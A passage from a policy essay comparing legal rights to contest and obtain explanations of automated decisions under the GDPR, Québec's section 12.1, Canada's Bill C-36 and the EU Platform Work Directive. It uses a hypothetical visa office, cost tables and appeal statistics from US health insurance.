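The narrowest position is to keep the European rule. The best argument for it is that when a competent person has really judged a case, the person affected can use ordinary complaints and appeals. The rule also limits the burden on organisations. National Magazine's *Protecting privacy in the era of AI* criticised an earlier Canadian text on similar grounds. That text treated all automated decisions as equally significant and could have required an explanation of any of them.

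That complaint is about trivial decisions. A law can exclude those by requiring a significant effect, as Bill C-36 does, so it does not also need the word "solely".

The narrow position might leave every applicant to the invented office without a special right against the label. The office could argue that a human really decided all 1,060 refusals, because officials spent 20 minutes on each of the 900 red ones and went against the rating in the 160 green ones. An applicant can also spend months arguing about whether she has a right before anyone looks at her case.

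#### Anyone whose decision the software materially influenced

A broader right to object would apply whenever the software materially affected how the office handled the case. The strongest argument for it is that wrong data, a bad factor or a mistaken route harms people in the same way whether the official is careful or careless. It would also remove the reason to hire token reviewers. The privacy commissioner's final recommendations and Bill C-36 both move toward this rule, although neither uses the word "materially".

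Triage influences the outcome for every applicant. If all 1,060 refused applicants asked for a fresh 20-minute review, the office would need about 353 hours on top of the 800 it already spends. Applicants still waiting for a first decision would then wait longer.

Repeated review also helps people who are trying to cheat. Suppose an official misses a particular forgery 30% of the time. If the forger gets a second, independent review, the chance that at least one official misses it rises to 51%. Giving the second official the first one's findings would remove most of that advantage if the first official found something specific, but not if the refusal rested on a general suspicion. Snyder Caron and Gupta mention a milder form of gaming in South Korea, where job applicants were taking classes in how to impress interview software. A right to reach a human might reduce the need for such classes,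 but applicants would presumably learn how to impress human reviewers instead.

A fresh decision may also be no better than the old one. Suppose that a second official would disagree with the first on 10% of refused files because they are borderline. Reviewing the 900 red refusals would then produce 90 approvals even if the label had influenced nobody. Nobody objects to an approval, so these reviews would not find any wrongful approvals. Neither the office nor campaigners should therefore take 90 changed decisions as proof that the software was biased.

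#### A presumption that the review was nominal

Under a third rule, an office would have to treat a review as nominal unless its own records showed otherwise. The applicant would only have to show that software had scored or sorted her case, and make a request. This would put the burden of proof on the office, which holds the evidence, much as the Amsterdam appeal court put it on Uber. The GDPR already requires controllers to be able to demonstrate that they comply with its principles. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada also wanted a duty to keep records, partly so that people could exercise their rights.

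It would also take less time than reviewing everybody. If the records were inadequate for one in ten of the red refusals and all of the green ones, 250 people could demand a fresh review, and those reviews would take about 83 hours in total. The office could reduce the number of people who qualify by keeping better records or spending more time on the green files.

Good records include more than a time log. Aler Tubella and colleagues say that examining a contested decision requires the inputs, the relevant circumstances at the time and the version of the software that produced the result. They acknowledge that keeping these records can be technically hard and can conflict with privacy. A small employer might find it cheaper to stop using the software, which is not necessarily a bad result. It might also find it cheaper to buy a product that generates reassuring records automatically, which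 would be a bad result.

The greatest danger here is that the organisation will game the log, since reviewers can leave files open just to satisfy it. Some conscientious officials will also get no credit for good work they forgot to record. An office should be able to fill gaps in its records with other evidence, such as a letter in which the official asked the applicant a specific question. An applicant should also be able to rebut a record by showing that the official overlooked the documents listed in it.

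A less obvious weakness of the presumption is that it would not help the applicant who scored 0.71. The office can prove that a trained official spent 20 minutes on her case, so her review was not nominal, but the label may well have affected the result. To help her, the law would have to require records showing that the official recorded a view before seeing the label, or had no access to it. That is a stricter test than regulators now apply, but an office could meet it by changing when the label appears on the screen.

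#### Matching the rule to the target

None of these rules suits all five targets. Errors in the data, the score and the routing occur before any official opens the file, so the right to object to them should not depend on what the official did later. Material influence is the better test for these errors, and they are fairly easy to remedy, since correcting a fact or recalculating a score does not usually require another 20-minute review.

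The presumption fits objections to the review itself, which dispute what happened inside the office and take an official's time to remedy. Ordinary appeals can still handle objections to the outcome, provided the person hearing the appeal has not seen the score. Where there is no appeal, as for many rejected job applicants, a fresh review is the closest substitute, but employers that reject thousands of people will have the strongest reason to resist it.

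The narrow European test would then mainly determine whether a controller may automate a decision at all. The applicant could have her route history examined without proving anything about the official. She would get a fresh review unless the office could show that the official had judged her evidence before the red label appeared.

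## Running objection and explanation as one procedure

Someone who objects without knowing the reasons for a decision has to guess what to challenge. If the applicant who scored 0.71 has only her refusal letter, she may send a letter from her employer, which cannot change her score. An explanation without a remedy also leaves the decision in place. CK, the Austrian phone customer, won her right to an explanation in 2025, but the judgment did not give her the €10 contract that the operator had refused her years before.

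Handling the two rights separately also wastes time, since the reasons for a decision can arrive after the deadline for objecting to it. A Québec law and an EU law put both rights in a single sequence.

### Québec's section 12.1

A 2021 reform added section 12.1 to Québec's *Act respecting the protection of personal information in the private sector* (1993), effective September 2023. The section applies when a business makes a decision "based exclusively on an automated processing" of personal information. The business must tell the person that it did so by the time it announces the decision. If the person asks, it must also disclose the information it used, the reasons and main factors behind the decision, and the right to have the information corrected. It must let the person "submit observations" to an employee who is in a position to review the decision.

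The word "exclusively" causes the same problem as "solely" does in Europe. A legal commentary, Mondaq's *Automated decision making what Québec's Bill 64 reforms mean for business*, describes section 12.1 as covering decisions made "without independent human judgment". That reading would include decisions where a manager just confirms a score, but the quoted phrase is not in the act. The section does not apply if software only supports a real human decision.

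The section also sets no deadline for the explanation or the review, and does not require the employee to reply. The same act is much stricter about requests to see or correct personal information. A business has 30 days to answer those, and silence counts as a refusal, which the person can take to the Commission d'accès à l'information, Québec's privacy regulator. In a dispute over a correction, the business has to prove that the information is right, unless it came from the person or with their consent. These rules protect a rejected borrower whose file contains a mistake, but one who thinks the lender should not have used a factor at all can only send observations.

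The regulator can at least penalise a business that fails to give notice or refuses to accept observations, which is more than Canada's federal Bill C-36 offers. Businesses must also keep the information behind a decision for at least a year, so a reviewer should be able to examine it.

### The Platform Work Directive

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, protects people who get work through apps such as Uber or Deliveroo. It covers systems that companies use "to take or support" decisions that significantly affect them, including decisions about hiring, pay, access to jobs and suspension. The rules therefore still apply when a manager approves what the software recommends.

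| | Québec, section 12.1 | Platform Work Directive, mainly Articles 10 and 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A decision made exclusively by automated means | A significant decision that software takes or supports |
| Notice | By the time the person learns of the decision | By the first working day, or before recruitment starts |
| Reasons | On request, with no deadline | Without undue delay, and in writing by the day a serious decision takes effect |
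| Who must answer | An employee able to review the decision | A trained contact person explains, and the platform reviews |
| Reply to an objection | Not required | In writing, within two weeks |
| If the objection is right | Correction of wrong information | Rectification or compensation, and steps to prevent a repeat |

Article 10 adds that a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or end someone's account. The directive doesn't define how much that person has to do, so the review could again be nominal. It does require platforms to employ enough people to oversee their systems, give them authority to override the software, and protect them from dismissal or discipline for doing this work. Those protections are for staff who oversee and evaluate the system, so they may not cover a junior employee whose job is to sign suspensions.

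The deadlines in Article 11 are also poorly coordinated. A platform has two weeks to reply to a request for review, but it must correct an unlawful decision within two weeks of making it. Suppose it wrongly suspends a driver on 1 March and the driver asks for a review on 8 March. The reply is due by 22 March, a week after the platform should have corrected the mistake. Nothing in the article lifts the suspension in the meantime, so a driver who normally earns €500 a week could lose €1,500 before getting a reply and would have to seek compensation afterwards.

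Article 11 also does not require the reviewer to be a different person from the one who made the decision. It excludes "business users" as defined in a separate EU regulation on online platforms, which has its own rules on reasons and complaints. Platforms will presumably argue that many of their self-employed workers are business users.

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so, according to a Hungarian news report (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). A few others already comply with parts of the directive. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not even published a draft by 1 December (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). Unions fear that some governments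 will use the occasion to weaken existing labour law (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*).

On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026). It can ask the EU's Court of Justice to fine those that do not. Until a country adopts national rules, its workers generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company. Once it does, data protection authorities can enforce Articles 7 to 11 with fines up to the GDPR maximum of €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

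### One procedure for the refused applicant

Neither law would help the visa applicant, but the invented office could combine their better parts. The deadlines in this table are suggestions.

| Step | Deadline | What happens | Design choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | On the application form, and again with the refusal | The office tells her that software sorts applications and that she can object | She does not have to ask |
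| Record of human involvement | With the refusal | The office shows who handled her file and that the official saw the red label first | The office produces the evidence |
| Explanation | With the refusal | The office tells her what sent her file to red and what would have changed that | Her time to object starts only now |
| Objection | 28 days | She sends a bank statement, disputes the use of her travel route and asks for a fresh review | She gives reasons, and the refusal has no further consequences for now |
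| Fresh review | 14 days from the objection | Another official decides without having seen the score | The reviewer is independent of the first official |
| Reasoned reply | The same 14 days | The office answers each point | The office has to justify its factors, and silence counts as a refusal |
| Outside appeal | 28 days from the reply or the missed deadline | A tribunal sees the complete record and can replace the decision | The tribunal is independent of the office |

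The record and the explanation should come with the refusal because people who have to request them often won't. If the office leaves either out, her 28 days do not start, so it has a reason to send them promptly.

Suspending the refusal does not give her a visa, but it can pause the refusal's side effects. The office can stop the refusal from adding 0.10 to her next score, keep her file open and wait before telling other agencies. People who could lose something they already have, such as a benefit or a driver's account, need a fuller suspension that lets them keep it during the review.

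That protection costs money. Suppose 100 people object to losing a benefit of €200 a week, the review takes two weeks, and 30 of them turn out to be right. If the office keeps paying everyone, it spends €28,000 on the 70 who were not entitled to the benefit, some of which it could recover. If it stops paying, the 30 who were entitled each go without €400 and may be unable to pay rent. For most benefits, it seems better to risk paying people who are not entitled. A driver accused of assaulting a passenger would be a different case, and the platform could suspend the account but keep paying the driver until the review ends.

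Québec's rule on corrections is a good model for the burden of proof. The applicant has to supply the bank statement, and the office has to justify counting her route against her.

The fresh review is the hardest step to design, because her objection would reveal the label, which the new official is not supposed to know. Her letter might begin, for example, "your software rated me red because of my route." The office therefore needs to divide her objection. A clerk adds the bank statement and any arguments about her circumstances to the file, and sends her complaint about the route to an analyst who can examine the score. The official and the analyst work separately, and the reply combines their answers.

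Even then, an official who knows that a file comes from an objector can guess its colour, since most of the office's refusals were in the red stream. Mixing objections with new applications would make this harder and add little work, because somebody has to decide the new applications anyway. The reviewer should not work for the first official's manager, and nobody should set a target for how many refusals the reviewers uphold.

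If the fresh reviewer refuses the applicant even with the bank statement, the reply should tell her what the reviewer found unconvincing, whether the office will keep using her route, and on what evidence. The review should never leave her worse off, for example by adding a ban on future applications, because people with good objections would then be afraid to make them.

If the office misses its deadline, she can go straight to the tribunal, as a person in Québec can go to the regulator over an unanswered correction request. A tougher rule would treat silence as agreement with the objection. That would suit a suspended driver, whose account would be restored after 14 days. It would be a bad way to grant visas, because a forger could get one whenever the office fell behind.

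### How many people contest decisions

Nobody knows how often people contest automated decisions in general. The ICO's draft impact assessment found no reliable count of the people such decisions affect in Britain, though the ICO thinks the number is probably in the millions. Without that count, nobody can calculate a rate. The assessment estimates that reading the new guidance will cost each organisation £111, but lists the cost of answering people's requests without a figure.

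The best large-scale figures come from American health insurance, where patients often need their insurer's approval before treatment. They cover all refusals, whether or not software played a part. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) analyses private plans within Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. Insurers refused 4.1 million requests in full or in part, and patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of those refusals. Insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed refusals.

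That is roughly 380,000 successful appeals, and about 3.6 million refusals that nobody challenged. People are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, so the 80.7% success rate can't be assumed to apply to the unchallenged refusals. But if one in ten of those would have been overturned on appeal, another 360,000 people missed out on treatment their insurer should have covered, or had to find another way to get it.

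Data from the part of Medicare that the government runs itself fit this idea of selection. In 2022, people appealed 19.6% of refusals for ambulance transport and won 26.3% of those appeals. They appealed only 1.5% of refusals for medical equipment such as wheelchairs, but won 63.9% of those appeals. With so few types of service to compare, other explanations are possible. Appeal rates also varied widely among the private insurers, from 1.6% at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS Health. All of them reversed more than half of their appealed decisions, with Kaiser the lowest at 51%.

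According to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), in 2025 the largest insurers reversed 67% of appealed refusals in private Medicare plans, 47% in plans for people on low incomes, and 43% in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. The 2025 figures exclude some requests included in the 2024 figure of 80.7%, so the fall to 67% does not show that appeals became harder to win.

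If a private Medicare plan rejects an appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, which does not happen in the other two. The US health department's inspector general has suggested that this makes insurers more careful at the first appeal. The visa office could likewise send every rejected objection to the tribunal automatically. But KFF also notes that a reversal may mean only that the first request lacked a document. A reversal made after the applicant supplied the missing bank statement would be of that kind.

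The insurance figures do not show which patients failed to appeal. Patients have doctors who know the system and can appeal for them, whereas a refused job applicant usually has nobody. Fear may also keep platform workers from complaining about the software, although the directive forbids platforms to retaliate. Human Rights Watch, where Simet and Bacciarelli work, interviewed drivers in a dozen countries who had accepted unsafe rides because refusing might lower their ratings. In its survey of Texas platform workers, nearly a third reported that an algorithm had deactivated their account at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared. Like the insurance data, this suggests that first decisions are often wrong, but the survey results are self-reported.

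Experiments give some idea of what people want from the procedure. In a 2023 study, Mireia Yurrita and colleagues showed 267 people descriptions of a loan decision. Explanations improved people's view of the information they received, and a way to contest the decision improved their view of the process. Human oversight made no detectable difference. Henrietta Lyons and colleagues found in 2022 that people preferred reviews by a human, with a chance to take part and a quick answer. These findings support giving applicants both rights and setting a short deadline for the reply. They also suggest that telling people a human was involved does little by itself.

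Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues had less encouraging results in 2020, when they tested several ways to appeal against a social media platform's moderation decisions. None of the appeal methods made people see the system as fairer than having no appeal. Participants often objected to the platform's rules or to automation itself, which an appeal about one post could not change. All three studies measured opinions, and a procedure can feel fair and still reach the wrong result, so an office should not use satisfaction surveys in place of blind reviews.

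### What the procedure would cost

If 20% of the 900 people refused in the red stream object, the office gets 180 objections. At 45 minutes each, the reviews take 135 hours, about 17% on top of the 800 hours it already spends examining applications. For one official working 37.5 hours a week, that is less than four weeks' work. The general formula is:

extra hours = 900 × share who object × minutes per review ÷ 60

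| Share who object | Objections | 20 minutes each | 45 minutes each | 90 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 15 hours (2%) | 34 hours (4%) | 68 hours (8%) |
| 11.5%, as in private Medicare plans | About 104 | 35 hours (4%) | 78 hours (10%) | 155 hours (19%) |
| 20% | 180 | 60 hours (8%) | 135 hours (17%) | 270 hours (34%) |
| 50% | 450 | 150 hours (19%) | 338 hours (42%) | 675 hours (84%) |

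The percentages are shares of the original 800 hours. Making it easier to object would probably raise the figures in the first column, and an office that sends everybody a clear explanation should expect more objections than American insurers get. The explanations could also reduce weak objections, since people who learn that a correct fact decided their case may see no point in objecting. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger.

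The table does not include the analyst's work. Suppose 60 of the 180 objectors dispute the use of their travel route. Spending an hour on a separate answer to each would take 60 hours and produce 60 versions of the same argument. One proper study of whether the route predicts overstaying might take 40 hours, and the office could send the result to all 60.

An office under pressure might be tempted to have software sort the objections too, so that promising ones get 45 minutes of review and the rest get two. People in the second group would again have reason to complain that software decided how much human attention their case received, and they would have one fewer way to pursue that complaint.

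### Complaints by associations

A union that sees 200 suspensions may notice that most followed a strike, a pattern a driver can't see from one suspension. In 2020, in a case brought by Italian unions, a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system had unlawfully penalised riders who missed work, even when they were ill or on strike. One rider would have found it hard to show that the rule hurt a whole group. In France, 171 Uber drivers also complained together, through a human rights organisation.

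The European Union's directive gives associations several tools for this. Where national law allows, a worker's representative can ask for the review on the worker's behalf. Representatives and organisations with a legitimate interest can also take part in court cases and complaints to authorities. Platforms must give workers' representatives detailed information about their systems, and those with more than 250 workers in a country must pay for an expert to help the representatives understand a planned change. Courts can order a platform to disclose evidence, including confidential evidence. Representatives of self-employed people have fewer of these rights, mostly those that concern the protection of personal data.

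Québec's act allows a group to bring a dispute to the regulator through a representative, but only over matters such as access and correction. Someone with a complaint under section 12.1 can ask the regulator to investigate, and can do so anonymously. The GDPR lets people authorise a non-profit body to complain for them, and lets each EU country decide whether such bodies may also act without being asked.

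Group complaints have a drawback for their members. An association may want a ruling that changes the system, while a suspended driver wants the account back this week and might accept a private settlement. The visa office could serve both aims by deciding each person's case within 14 days and continuing to investigate the shared complaint afterwards.

### Helping people who never object

Suppose one objector proves that the office's software fails to register bank statements sent as photographs. The office searches its 2,000 red files and finds 120 that would have gone into the green stream without this fault. If officials refused them at the usual red rate, 54 people were refused, and at a 20% objection rate only about 11 of them would have objected. Reviewing the other 43 cases at 45 minutes each would take about 32 hours. The office should do this without waiting for those people to ask,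 because they don't know about the fault.

Article 11 of the directive partly provides for this. When a decision has infringed a worker's rights, the platform must take the steps needed to avoid such decisions in future, which may mean changing the system or no longer using it. The article does not expressly require the platform to reopen similar decisions it has already made.

Aler Tubella and colleagues would limit their formal rule checks to contested decisions, since checking every decision may take too many resources. They also propose re-running a decision through the checking software if the original records are incomplete. Once an objection reveals a fault, the visa office could use the same method to look for everyone affected. But if it checks decisions only after someone complains, it will never find faults that affect only people who don't complain.

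Those people may also differ from the ones who object. In the invented office's red stream, the office refused 270 people from group A and 630 from group B. If 30% of group A object but only 10% of group B do, the office receives 81 objections from group A and 63 from group B. Group B then has 70% of the refusals but 44% of the objections. An office that used only objections to improve its software would mostly fix group A's problems.

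The remedy is to review a random sample of the refusals that nobody contested. Reviewing 90 of them at 45 minutes each would take about 68 hours. If reviewers disagreed with a much larger share of group B's refusals than of group A's, the office would have found a problem that the objections did not reveal. The directive has a similar requirement for platforms, which must evaluate their systems' effects on workers at least every two years, with workers' representatives taking part.
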